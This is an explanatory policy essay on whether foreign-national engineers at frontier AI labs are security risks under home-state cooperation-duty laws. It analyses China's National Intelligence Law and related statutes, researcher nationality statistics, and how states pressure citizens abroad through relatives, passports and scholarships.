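# Foreign-National AI Researchers and the Compulsion Laws of Their Home States

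## Who are these researchers, and what is the worry about them?

Many of the engineers and scientists who build advanced AI systems in the United States and the United Kingdom are citizens of other countries. Some of those countries have cooperation-duty laws, which oblige citizens or organisations to help the state's intelligence or security services. Commentators most often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Governments, employers and researchers disagree about whether citizenship of such a state makes an engineer a security risk and, if so, how the harm would occur.

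In a typical case, an engineer grew up in a country with a cooperation-duty law, took a doctorate in California and now works at a frontier lab, one of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. She is still a citizen of that country, her home state, and her parents live there. Her job gives her access to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. She has done nothing wrong and nobody has approached her. The worry is what she would do if an officer of her home state's security service visited her parents.

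### What a lab holds, and who can reach it

The weights are the obvious target, because a thief who has them avoids the whole cost of training, though he still needs chips to run the model. The methods behind the weights may be worth as much: how the lab prepares its data, which model designs it chose, and which expensive experiments failed. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) lists novel algorithms and architectures alongside weights as things to guard, and for the riskiest models he would treat both the model and the methods for building it as state secrets. Labs also hold source code and plans for what they will train and release next.

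Unreleased models are another concern. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) points out that they are typically more capable and less constrained than the public versions, so an employee with access can draw dangerous information out of them on demand. Before a release, staff test whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks, and the person running the test is the first to see any dangerous answers.

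Foreign states have good reason to be interested in AI labs. David Feith called the labs "prime targets for foreign intelligence services" in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 testimony to the House intelligence committee. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to the same order, the undisputed evidence is that Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the military has it. An insider at the lab, meaning an employee or contractor who misuses granted access, would face the same limits and could take the model without learning what the Pentagon does with it.

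Sabotage is harder to rule out. In that lawsuit the government argued that Anthropic might hand over a "poisoned" update. The judge found no articulable basis for suspecting the company of this, and noted that the department and its contractors test each new model before they use it. Theft is probably more likely than sabotage, because a thief only has to get a copy out, while a lone employee who wanted to plant something would have to get it past both colleagues and those tests.

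Just Security sorts employees into three groups by access: a large majority who never need controlled information, a smaller group who query unreleased models or run the weapons and cyber tests, and a handful who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards. The engineer in the example belongs to the last group. A recruiter or product designer with the same nationality and family ties does not, and has little that an intelligence service would want. This grouping does not account well for know-how, though. A researcher who never touches the weights file may understand exactly why the last training run worked, and no log records that knowledge when she takes it home.

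A foreign state can sometimes obtain a lab's technology without an insider. Feith also describes hacking and distillation, neither of which is addressed by restrictions on staff. In distillation, outsiders put huge numbers of questions to a model through ordinary accounts and train their own model on the answers. The White House said in April 2026 that foreign entities, mainly in China, were doing this through tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

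### Compulsion, inducement and private gain

Public debate tends to conflate compulsion, inducement and theft for private gain. Compulsion means forcing a person to act against their wishes, by legal order or threat, and is what people have in mind when they cite a cooperation-duty law. Inducement means winning a person's help with money, a job, status or an appeal to loyalty. In the third case, a person steals to start a company or impress the next employer, without any state having asked them to.

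In the best-known AI case, a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. According to Feith, Ding took over 2,000 pages of confidential AI papers from Google while quietly setting up a company in China. Feith mentions no order from an intelligence service or threat to a relative; Ding wanted to get rich. The espionage charge still fits, because in US law it covers trade-secret theft by someone who intends or knows that a foreign government will benefit. So a case can involve China and end in an espionage conviction, yet be poor evidence that China's intelligence law turns citizens abroad into spies.

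This matters for policy because the remedies differ, and some of them work against each other.

The risk of compulsion depends on a state's leverage over a person, meaning whatever it can threaten, withhold or take away, such as relatives, property or a passport. Citizenship is at best a rough guide to this leverage. A naturalised American whose parents still live in the home state can be threatened through them, while a foreign citizen whose whole family has emigrated, and who never means to go back, is much less exposed. The compelled employee is also a victim, and the most useful thing she can do is tell her employer about the approach. She is unlikely to do so if she will lose her job for admitting to foreign pressure, and a rule that treats her citizenship as the problem makes her less likely to report it.

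Inducement requires a different defence, mainly disclosure of outside jobs, payments and affiliations. Money works on people of any nationality, but an appeal to patriotism presumably works better on compatriots, which is the strongest reason to think nationality has some bearing here too. Employers can guard against theft for private gain with the ordinary tools of industrial security (download logs, limits on copying, checks when someone resigns), which apply to everyone. The threat of prison also deters people who hope to get rich, more than it will deter someone who is afraid for a relative.

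### How many people this concerns

Nobody outside the labs can say how many of their staff are citizens of states with cooperation-duty laws, because the companies do not publish the figures. The available counts cover prominent researchers, and nearly all classify them by birthplace or education, not citizenship.

The most quoted figure is that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were born or educated abroad. It comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 brief by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET took the hundred most-published AI researchers at US institutions between 2010 and 2021, the hundred most-cited and the hundred with the highest h-index (a measure that combines output and citations). Removing overlaps left 217 people, of whom at least 152 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Fifty came from China and 14 from India.

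People read too much into that figure in debates about lab security. The definition is broad enough to include an American with a master's degree from Oxford. People from China made up just under a quarter of the 217. About 74 percent of the group worked at universities when they published the papers in question. Most of the foreign-born researchers were over 45 and had probably arrived before 2010, so many have had time to become US citizens, though CSET makes no claim about anyone's legal status. CSET found that 82 of the 217, whatever their background, had written at least one paper with colleagues in China, so professional contact with China is common in this field.

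The other standard source is the talent tracker of MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank of the Paulson Institute. Its analysts took papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and assigned each author to the country of their first degree. Secondary accounts disagree about what one figure, 38 percent, measures. Just Security says it is the share of all authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences who took their first degree in China, and adds that 72 percent of China-educated researchers now work at US institutions.

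In the original figures, as VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* reports them, 38 percent of the top researchers working in the United States in 2022 had a Chinese first degree, up from 27 percent in 2019, and 37 percent had an American one. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) matches the combined total, reporting that researchers of American and Chinese origin together made up 75 percent of top-tier talent at US institutions in 2022. China's share of top-tier researchers worldwide was 47 percent.

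The other version matches a web page, also titled *The Global AI Talent Tracker* and labelled "Version 3.0", on the site that holds MacroPolo's archive. It is not safe to use, because someone has evidently altered the site's contents. MacroPolo announced in its closing notice there that no new work would appear on the site, and an article dated June 2020, *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers*, cites conference papers from 2024. The 72 percent also conflicts with better evidence. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, put the share of China-educated researchers at US institutions at 56 percent in 2019. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that by 2025 nearly 70 percent of China-educated researchers were staying in China.

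The newest count is in The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race*, whose journalists applied the MacroPolo method to a sample of papers from NeurIPS 2025. Set beside the earlier rounds, including the American shares that ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) gives, the series looks like this:

| NeurIPS year | All authors: Chinese first degree | All authors: US first degree | At US institutions: Chinese first degree | At US institutions: US first degree |
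|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 20% | 27% | 31% |
| 2022 | 47% | 18% | 38% | 37% |
| 2025 | 51% | 12% | about 35% | – |

Roughly one in three of the top researchers at American institutions started out at a Chinese university. That share has held fairly steady since 2022, while China's share of the world total kept rising. Most of those who came have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at US institutions six years later, 41 in companies and 40 as professors.

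The country of a researcher's first degree is an imperfect proxy for origin. Brookings' *US Security and Immigration Policies Threaten Its AI Leadership* gives the example of a member of the core team behind the video model Sora who was born and schooled in China but counts as American because they studied at Berkeley. Conversely, many people with Chinese degrees are now US citizens. The closest thing to an official count by citizenship is in the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), which puts non-US citizens at nearly half of those earning AI-relevant doctorates in the country. This figure covers the pool from which labs hire rather than their actual staff.

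Less data is available for Britain. City AM writes that the UK has only a small share of the world's AI talent, and MacroPolo found that it became slightly more popular as a place to work between 2019 and 2022. Neither gives the nationalities of staff at British labs.

A rule written around the US legal category of "foreign person" would miss some of the people the worry is about and catch many others. US export law restricts what a company may release to a foreign person, meaning someone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee. A Chinese engineer with a green card is not a foreign person, although she is still a Chinese citizen and Chinese law still applies to her. An Indian colleague may wait far longer for a green card and remain a foreign person in the meantime. In one common green-card class for people with advanced degrees, CSET put the wait at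 about four years for Chinese applicants, while Indians whose applications came up for review in late 2022 had already waited at least eleven.

### Three positions

Most proposals take one of three positions. The first would restrict by nationality, keeping citizens of certain states, or all foreign persons, away from the most capable models. Just Security, citing the news site The Information, says that Trump administration officials floated such a bar before industry objections kept it out of an executive order in June 2026. Arnold's call for federal clearance of staff at high-risk projects would have much the same effect, since US clearances generally go only to citizens. The second position would judge each person's ties and access. The Just Security article takes this view, and Feith, who is hawkish on China, comes close to it when he lists privileged access, conduct and undisclosed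 affiliations as the things to watch, but not nationality. The third rejects nationality as a ground for suspicion altogether. Its supporters point to prosecutions of Chinese researchers that collapsed and to the fear these left behind. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Much of the dispute between supporters of the second and third positions is about what counts as a tie. Nearly every Chinese citizen abroad has relatives in China, so a test that gives heavy weight to relatives will in practice sort people by nationality.

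## What do cooperation-duty laws require of a citizen living abroad?

A rule that sorts engineers by nationality assumes that citizens are legally required to help their home state's intelligence services wherever they live. For China, that assumption rests mostly on one sentence of a short statute, the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Lawyers and China analysts disagree about what the sentence requires, whether it binds anyone outside China, and what happens to a person who ignores it.

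### What the National Intelligence Law provides

The law has 32 articles and took effect on 28 June 2017. China's legislature amended it in April 2018, according to Du and Yu (2020).

Under Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, any organisation or citizen "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" (translation from Tanner 2017, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*). They must also keep secret whatever they learn about that work, and the state promises to protect those who help.

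Article 14 lets officers invoke the duty. In Du and Yu's translation, an agency doing lawful intelligence work "may require any relevant department, organization or citizen to give necessary support". The law defines neither "relevant" nor "necessary". On the most natural reading, a citizen whom no officer has approached has no duty except to keep secrets.

Article 16 lets officers with the right papers enter restricted places, question individuals and examine their files, and Article 17 lets them requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings. Tanner points out that neither article is limited to Chinese citizens, so a foreigner working in Shanghai falls under both. They matter less to an engineer in California, where a Chinese officer has no power to enter or search anything.

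Article 10 allows the agencies to use the necessary means to work at home and abroad. Article 7 has no wording about place, so whether it reaches emigrants depends on more general legal principles. People often misread Article 10 as describing where citizens must cooperate, rather than where the agencies may operate. In an exchange on openparliament.ca, for example, a Canadian member of parliament quoted Articles 7 and 10 as proof that the law compels all Chinese nationals, "at home and abroad", to collaborate with state agents on request.

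Under Article 11, the agencies should collect information about acts that harm China's security or interests, where foreigners commit, direct or fund those acts, or collude in them with people in China. The stated purpose is to prevent, stop or punish the acts. Read alone, the article covers spying and subversion but not the weights of an American AI model. Under Article 2, which is far broader, intelligence work informs major national decisions and safeguards, among other things, economic and social development. A training method that would save a Chinese company a year of failed experiments easily falls within that scope. The law doesn't specify which of the two articles limits what an officer may ask for.

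Article 28 sets the penalties for people who break the law and obstruct intelligence work. The agency can ask the offender's employer to discipline them, or the police or state security can warn them or detain them for up to 15 days. If the conduct amounts to a crime, criminal law applies. No article sets a penalty for simply failing to help.

The law also promises helpers commendation for significant contributions, protection if they or their close relatives are in danger, resettlement if they need it, and benefits if they are injured. *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, a paper published by the Canadian intelligence service, describes these promises as possibly the most novel part of the law for anyone who runs agents. Chinese services had usually left agents to fend for themselves, and the paper reports no known public case in which one helped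 an agent escape prosecution.

### Duties in other Chinese statutes

The National Security Law of 2015 contains a similar duty and a broader liability clause. Under Article 77, in DigiChina's translation, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), citizens and organisations must report signs of acts that harm national security, give truthful evidence about them, keep state secrets, and provide "necessary support and assistance" to security, police and military bodies. Article 13 makes anyone who fails in national security duties legally liable but leaves the punishment to other laws. Pieke, Drinhausen and Ohlberg, in a paper for the German parliament, call this statute the key component of the framework. They criticise the telecoms company Huawei for leaving it out of its expert analysis, which argued that Chinese law could not force the company to spy.

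A clause in Article 11 of the 2015 law extends beyond people with Chinese passports. It makes defending China's sovereignty and unity a common duty of all Chinese, expressly including "compatriots" in Taiwan. Chinese security law can thus be loose about whom it covers, but this clause concerns territorial unity and creates no duty to hand over technology.

The legislature revised the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law in 2023. Tanner describes the original as mainly defensive, since it requires citizens not to harm national security and organisations to prevent and stop espionage. The revision broadened what the law protects. According to Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national China centre, the law now covers documents, data and other material related to national security and interests, but does not define those interests.

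The revised law also deals with refusal more explicitly than the National Intelligence Law does. Article 32 of the revised law forbids people to refuse when state security officers investigating espionage ask them for information or evidence. Under Article 60, someone who knows that another person has committed an espionage crime and refuses to provide evidence of it faces up to ten days' detention. The same article lists deliberate obstruction of state security officers as a separate offence.

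Some duties fall only on companies. Article 79 of the National Security Law requires enterprises to cooperate with security measures that the authorities adopt, and the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to help the police and state security. These duties have little relevance to an engineer at a San Francisco lab unless she also has a business in China.

The Chinese authorities state these duties openly. In March 2024 the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency, reminded citizens and organisations in an explainer on the Cybersecurity Law to help it protect national security. Bishop (2024), in *MSS on cybersecurity law; Wang Yi; Handan murder; CSRC*, wondered why the ministry would advertise something so open to interpretation while Americans were arguing about TikTok. His translation of the reminder omits 依法 ("according to law"). The same phrase appears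 in Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, and much of the legal argument is about its effect there.

### Does "support" include stealing secrets?

Most critics start from Tanner's reading of the National Intelligence Law, which is that it marks a shift from defence to offence. Earlier statutes required citizens to watch for spies and report them, whereas this one requires them to help with "intelligence work", which it never defines. Article 2 ties that work to Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" concept of national security, which includes technology, the economy and culture. Tanner contrasts the law with Executive Order 12333, the main US rules for intelligence collection, which define their terms at length and list prohibitions. He writes about people and companies inside China, especially the Chinese colleagues of foreign businesspeople, and does not discuss emigrants.

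The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) goes further, saying that the Communist Party announced in 2017 that it would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. The text of the law contains nothing so specific. Article 14 mentions only support, assistance and cooperation, though an officer might well use it to ask for stolen files.

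The Chinese law professor Gu Bin accepted in the Financial Times that citizens must support intelligence work, but argued that the work "must be defensive in nature" and that the law does not authorise pre-emptive spying. The Diplomat (2019) replied that he had conceded the main point, and concluded that Chinese citizens must spy on one another. That conclusion goes further than Gu's concession, because a duty to support intelligence work could mean only answering an officer's questions. Gu's claim that the work must be defensive is still hard to accept. It fits Article 11, but not the broad aims in Article 2 or the permission in Article 10 to use whatever means are necessary abroad.

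Jeremy Daum, who writes for the translation site China Law Translate, makes the most careful case for a narrow reading. In *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024), he finds it "far from clear" that anyone intended Article 7 to require active participation in gathering or sharing information. He takes Article 11, which is about foreign-linked threats to China, as the best guide to what intelligence work means. He also notes that the law has no mechanism for enforcing the general duty and penalizes only people who obstruct. He thinks the phrase "in accordance with law" may be a real limit, since other statutes, such as the one protecting personal data, would still bind an officer who asked for help.

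The law's structure partly supports Daum. Article 12 separately allows the agencies to form "cooperative relations" with individuals and entrust them with tasks, which sounds like recruiting agents. The agencies would hardly need that power if every citizen already had to spy on demand. But Article 25 provides benefits for people who are disabled or die while supporting, assisting or cooperating with intelligence work, the same three verbs used in Article 7. Keeping a secret or lending an office is not normally dangerous, so the drafters evidently had riskier kinds of help in mind too.

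Tanner is right that the wording is broad enough to cover active help. That breadth doesn't show that the drafters meant to enlist the whole population as collectors, and Daum is more convincing on that point. The phrase "in accordance with law" is less reassuring than it looks. Tanner warned in 2017 that officials might keep the detailed rules secret or circulate them only internally, and a citizen could not hold an officer to rules she hadn't seen.

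### Can a citizen abroad refuse?

Carlsson states flatly that the duty covers Chinese citizens who live abroad. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* also describes participation in intelligence work as an obligation "regardless of geographic boundaries". In a 2018 opinion written for Huawei, the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun concluded instead that Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China were not subject to the law's "territorial jurisdiction".

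There are reasons to discount that opinion. Huawei paid for it, and Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* reports that the firm's managing partner is also its deputy Party secretary. Huawei publicised a favourable review by the British firm Clifford Chance as another independent legal opinion, but the review carried a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law. In 2019 the Swedish firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded instead that the law applies to all Chinese citizens. Its lawyers worked from an English translation and principles of international law, and they made no claim about how a Chinese court would rule.

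The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because international law generally allows a state to make rules for its nationals wherever they are, but not to enforce those rules on another country's soil without permission. Zhong Lun's sentence can therefore be correct about territory and still leave open whether an employee abroad is bound as a citizen. Article 7 refers to "any" citizen, without limiting the place, so Carlsson's reading is probably right, but it has limited practical effect. China may regard the engineer in California as bound, but no Chinese officer can detain her there, and no American court would order her to comply.

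American counterintelligence officials have tended to stress how these laws apply inside China. A 2023 bulletin from NCSC, the US government's counterintelligence centre, warned companies about the duties of citizens in China and of Chinese nationals who work there for American firms. It did not make the same claim about Chinese employees in the United States.

If an officer phones the engineer to ask for help and she refuses, whether she has broken the law depends on what "obstruct" means. Tanner notes that the law neither defines the word nor distinguishes it from a failure to cooperate, and that it gives no one a right to decline. Daum considers the same gap and finds no penalty for declining. The Counter-Espionage Law supports Daum's reading because it treats refusal and obstruction as different offences. But Article 13 of the National Security Law supports the opposite reading, because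 it attaches liability to a failure to perform security duties, which include providing support. A Chinese prosecutor who wanted to bring a case could probably find statutory language to support it.

Even then, the legal penalty is modest. Detention under Article 28 lasts at most 15 days. China's Criminal Law allows up to three years for obstructing state security work without violence, but only if the consequences are serious. It also lets the authorities overlook crimes that ordinary citizens commit abroad when the maximum sentence is three years or less. In the United States, stealing trade secrets for a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. If the engineer compared only these legal penalties, she would refuse the officer and stay in California.

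No prosecution of a Chinese citizen for refusing to help from abroad appears to be public, and Tanner, Carlsson and the Canadian paper do not mention one. In the Financial Times' *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* (2019), outside lawyers and analysts noted that the law had never been tested on the related question of whether a company can be forced to spy on its customers. The lack of cases is weak evidence in either direction. The agencies may rarely make such demands of people abroad, or they may not need a court when someone refuses. China also tries many security cases behind closed doors, so a prosecution might not become public.

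Carlsson concludes that the law made little practical difference to Chinese citizens. She argues that they already had to cooperate before 2017 because of the basic balance of power between the individual and a party-state whose courts will not restrain it. The Canadian paper likewise lists "compelling cooperation from PRC citizens" among the practices that the law merely made official. Daum similarly thinks a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist whatever Article 7 means.

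If a state's ability to pressure its citizens abroad does not depend on having a cooperation-duty law, a government that uses such laws to decide which nationalities are risky is using the wrong test. In that case, repealing Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law would not make a Chinese engineer any safer from pressure, and a state with no such law could press its citizens just as hard.

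### What other states can demand

Russia's statutes require less of individuals than China's do. The 1995 law on the Federal Security Service (FSB) requires organisations to assist the service, but it allows the service to enlist individuals only with their consent. The 1996 law on foreign intelligence likewise refers to people who have agreed to cooperate. Few security officers would rate a Russian engineer as a smaller risk than a Chinese one, although the text of these laws alone would imply that rating. The greater legal threat to Russians abroad is the treason law, which covers assistance to a foreign state against Russia's security. A Russian citizen whose employer works for the Pentagon might reasonably worry about that law before a trip home.

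Friendly states also have compulsory powers. Most of these powers apply to people or companies because of what they do or hold, and citizenship matters little.

| State | What it can demand of a private person | What it demands of companies |
|---|---|---|
| China | Support for intelligence and security work; evidence about espionage | Cooperation with security measures; technical help from network operators |
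| Russia | Covert help, but by law only with consent | Assistance to the FSB; interception equipment in telecoms networks |
| United Kingdom | Passwords or decryption keys, after a formal notice | Interception and other technical help from telecoms operators |
| United States | Testimony or documents under a court's subpoena, even from a citizen abroad | Customer data and help with surveillance |
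| Australia | Help with unlocking a device or data, under an order | Technical help, including new capabilities built for the purpose |

The American subpoena is the closest Western parallel to a cooperation duty that applies to citizens abroad. In the 1920s the oil executive Harry Blackmer stayed in France to avoid testifying about the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. An American court fined him $60,000 for contempt, and the Supreme Court upheld the fine in 1932. The government needed no power over him in France because it could take the money from property he had left in the United States. His duty was narrow, however, because he only had to give evidence in a specific criminal case, under a court order that he could and did contest with his own lawyers.

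Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 caused a dispute like the one about Chinese engineers. The Act lets agencies require "designated communications providers" to help them access data, a term that covers individuals who develop software as well as foreign firms with Australian users. Critics feared that an agency could secretly order a single Australian employee to build a back door into an employer's product. The government answered that notices would go to the company, not to staff acting as employees, and the Act prohibits demands for a "systemic weakness". Some foreign customers still wondered whether they could trust Australian programmers. No Western government seems to have barred Australians from sensitive work as a result.

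*5G and National Security*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, compares Huawei and ZTE to American online services after the 2013 revelations about the National Security Agency, since both groups must meet the demands of the markets where they sell and of the intelligence agencies at home. For companies the comparison is fair up to a point, but Tanner identifies a difference. American companies and foundations have gone to federal court to fight national security letters, which are secret demands for customer records, while China's law has no procedure for suspending an improper demand. Its Article 27 does let people report or accuse officers who abuse their powers, but Tanner thinks a company might have to complain to the same agency that made the demand.

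The two systems differ more in what they require of individuals. China places a general, open-ended duty on its citizens to support its intelligence services, while none of the three friendly states does. This difference remains even on Daum's narrow reading.

### Who counts as a Chinese citizen

Article 7 binds citizens, and China's Nationality Law of 1980 seems to let an engineer escape it by becoming an American citizen. The law does not recognise dual nationality. Under its Article 9, a Chinese citizen who has settled abroad and voluntarily takes a foreign nationality automatically loses Chinese nationality, but one who only gets a green card does not.

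Carlsson's account is less comforting. She says that if a Chinese citizen acquires another nationality without giving up the first, China does not recognise the new one. The two descriptions can both be true, because automatic loss applies only to people who have settled abroad, and someone who took a second passport while still living in China has not. But Chinese officials decide who has settled, and a person in their custody is poorly placed to dispute their decision.

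A child born abroad to Chinese parents is a Chinese citizen unless a parent had settled abroad and the child acquired a foreign nationality at birth. Many Chinese graduate students in the 1990s had children in the United States while on temporary visas, and some of those children are now old enough to work at a frontier lab. They are Americans by birth and may never have held a Chinese passport, but China may still consider them its citizens. A US employer who checks for foreign nationality would not notice them, and they may not know their status themselves.

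A person's home state and adopted country can disagree about his citizenship, as China and Sweden did over Gui Minhai. Gui was born in China, became a Swedish citizen in the 1990s and later published gossipy books about Chinese leaders in Hong Kong. He disappeared from his holiday home in Thailand in October 2015 and turned up in Chinese custody. In 2020 a court in Ningbo sentenced him to ten years in prison for illegally providing intelligence overseas, and said he had applied to have his Chinese citizenship restored. Sweden still regards him as Swedish. Carlsson cites the case as evidence that China may not respect a person's renunciation of Chinese citizenship.

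The Chinese authorities claimed that Gui had regained Chinese nationality, which the Nationality Law permits on application. He supposedly applied while they were holding him. They did not punish him for refusing to spy. The case is good evidence that a foreign passport gives limited protection to someone China already holds, but much weaker evidence about a naturalised engineer who stays in California.

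Carlsson also argues that China's leaders define who is Chinese more broadly than their nationality law does, by ethnicity and descent, possibly across several generations. She expects people of Chinese origin to face more surveillance and pressure as a result, whatever passport they carry. She concludes that, in practice, leverage inside China matters more than citizenship. She does not conclude that employers should treat descent as a risk factor, though they could easily draw that ugly inference from her argument.

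## How does a state put pressure on a citizen who works abroad?

A Chinese officer cannot arrest an engineer in California, so he can threaten only what she has in China or what she needs from a Chinese office. According to Carlsson, the state can still use relatives and property to put pressure on someone who has changed nationality. It can also use passports, visits home, scholarships and career prospects, but each of these works only on people in certain circumstances.

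### What officials can threaten or withhold

A state can probably exert the most pressure through the citizen's relatives at home, and this requires no agent in the United States. For example, police might call in a researcher's parents to talk about her, and the parents then phone her. The officers can mention her father's pension or her brother's promotion without making an outright threat, which leaves her with little definite to report. The Congressional Research Service's *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy* (2026) lists such "coercion by proxy" among the known long-distance tactics. How well it works depends on which relatives still live in the home country, how much they need from the state and how close she is to them.

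Sometimes officials send a relative to pressure the target in person. In 2017, men working for the Chinese government flew the elderly father of a former Wuhan official to New Jersey to urge his son, whom China accused of corruption, to return. A Brooklyn jury convicted three people over the scheme in 2023.

A state can threaten to seize a flat or shares that a citizen owns at home or expects to inherit. An emigrant can sell in advance, but China normally lets individuals convert only $50,000 a year into foreign currency, so moving the value of a Shanghai flat abroad may take many years. Threats to property are weaker than threats to relatives, because an engineer on a frontier lab's salary can afford to lose a flat, and the state can no longer use the flat as a threat once it has seized it.

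The Congressional Research Service counts revoking a citizen's passport and refusing her consular services as tools of pressure in their own right. Someone on an American work visa generally needs a valid passport to extend her stay, so she could eventually lose her job if the consulate delays her renewal. A green-card holder can stay without a valid passport, though travel becomes difficult. A naturalised American from China no longer needs a Chinese passport, but she needs a Chinese visa to visit her parents there, and a Chinese consulate decides whether she gets it.

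A citizen who travels home comes within reach of the police. China also imposes exit bans, orders that stop someone from leaving the country, on both citizens and foreigners. Between 2018 and 2021 it kept two American siblings there, apparently to make their father, a fugitive banker, return. An engineer can avoid these risks by never going back, but that is hard if her mother is ill.

Scholarships can come with reporting duties. The main evidence is *Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford*, a May 2025 investigation by The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. It estimates that the China Scholarship Council, a government body, funds 15 percent of Chinese students at American universities. It cites unnamed experts who say recipients must regularly send "Situation Reports" about their research to Chinese diplomatic missions. It also cites Radio Free Asia's finding that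 recipients signed loyalty pledges backed by guarantors, often relatives, who would have to pay if the student broke the pledge. Most funders want progress reports, and a report on work that the student will publish anyway reveals little. The guarantee is more worrying because it can outlast the degree. These scholarships normally oblige graduates to return and work in China for two years, so a former scholar who took a job in California may owe money, and so may her guarantors.

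A state can use career prospects to put pressure on citizens who plan to return. A young researcher who hopes for a chair at a Chinese university has reason to keep officials happy. Those officials can also offer the chair as a reward, so the pressure can be inducement as well as compulsion. Sheehan and Zhuang found that most established emigrants stay abroad, so this pressure has little force with them.

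To get a training method from a researcher they have leverage over, officers must also know what she has access to, reach her privately and be able to tell whether what she sends is genuine. Matthew Turpin, a former China director at the US National Security Council, told The Stanford Review that finding out what someone has access to is easy. He said the Chinese government collects a lot of data on its students overseas and has a good idea of who is working on what.

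### What the repression data cover

The best-known dataset on states that pursue people abroad comes from Freedom House, an American organisation that campaigns for democracy. *Collaboration and Resistance*, by its researchers Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026), records 126 new incidents of transnational repression in 2025, bringing the total since 2014 to 1,375, attributed to 54 governments. China accounts for 319 of these, nearly a quarter, followed by Turkey with 160, Russia with 100 and Tajikistan with 94.

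The count includes only direct physical incidents: killings, assaults, abductions, detentions, unlawful deportations and unexplained disappearances. In 2025 there were 49 detentions and 48 unlawful deportations, which usually require help from the host country's authorities. More than half of the year's incidents (69) took place in Southeast Asia and East Africa, where governments provided that help. Thailand, for example, handed 40 Uyghur men to China in February. Europe had 14 incidents and the Americas had 10.

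Host governments can increase the danger without meaning to. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan describe how the United States deported two Russians in 2025, a dissident and an army deserter, and Russia arrested both when they landed. An engineer with a work visa and a good lawyer is far better placed than an asylum seeker, but both, unlike a naturalised citizen, depend on the host state's permission to stay.

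Freedom House says in *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025*, the press release for the new edition, that it works from media stories, civil society reports and other public material, and that it probably captures only a small fraction of cases. The Congressional Research Service notes that Freedom House does not count individual cases of threats to relatives or online intimidation, because they are so hard to quantify. The figures therefore omit the kind of pressure most likely to sway an engineer, which is a worse gap for this question than the general undercount.

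Freedom House's definition also excludes the engineer, because it covers only attempts to silence dissent. The victims in its latest edition are opposition politicians, activists, journalists, and members of religious and ethnic minorities. If police visited an engineer's mother to get hold of a training method, the incident would not qualify for the database, even if they beat the mother. The absence of engineers from the data is therefore not evidence that states don't put pressure on them.

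The data show that many governments are willing to hurt people abroad and don't need a cooperation-duty law to do it. Turkey, Tajikistan and Egypt are all among the top five, and they rarely come up in the debate about such laws.

The figures for dissidents are not a reliable guide to the odds that engineers face. A dissident can comply by staying silent, which is easy and legal, but an engineer asked for model weights would have to commit a serious crime and would probably face more contact and more requests afterwards. The engineer can also go to the FBI at any point, and an officer who opens with a threat reveals what he is after. These are good reasons for a state to prefer money or flattery to threats. But the weights of a frontier model are worth far more to a state than one critic's silence, so it might accept much more risk to get them.

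### What the security services describe

The head of MI5 said in his annual speech in October 2025 that the number of people the service was investigating over state threats had risen by 35 percent in a year (McCallum, 2025, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*). In discussing China, he treated technology and intimidation as separate problems. On technology, he described "a steady stream of attempts to lure UK academic experts". His example of intimidation was the bounties that Hong Kong police had placed on pro-democracy activists in Britain.

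MI5 has kept to this pattern since. In February 2026 McCallum briefed leaders of more than 70 universities on how hostile states use professional networking sites and "financial lures" to cultivate staff and students, according to the UK government's *Intelligence agencies provide briefings on foreign interference*. The briefing also covered pressure to censor research and teaching, which again concerns what people say more than what technology they hold.

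*‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026) reports the clearest case involving AI, an alert that MI5 published on 30 September about the China General Technology Research Institute. MI5 says the institute exists mainly to fund academic research that improves the technical capability of China's Ministry of State Security. More than 100 UK-linked academics had worked on its projects, which included AI, cybersecurity and ways of hiding messages inside ordinary files. MI5 accepts that many of them acted in good faith and that some may not have known who was paying. China rejected the allegation. If MI5 is right, a Chinese intelligence service obtained useful research, some of it on AI, by paying for it, and there is no suggestion that it threatened any of the academics.

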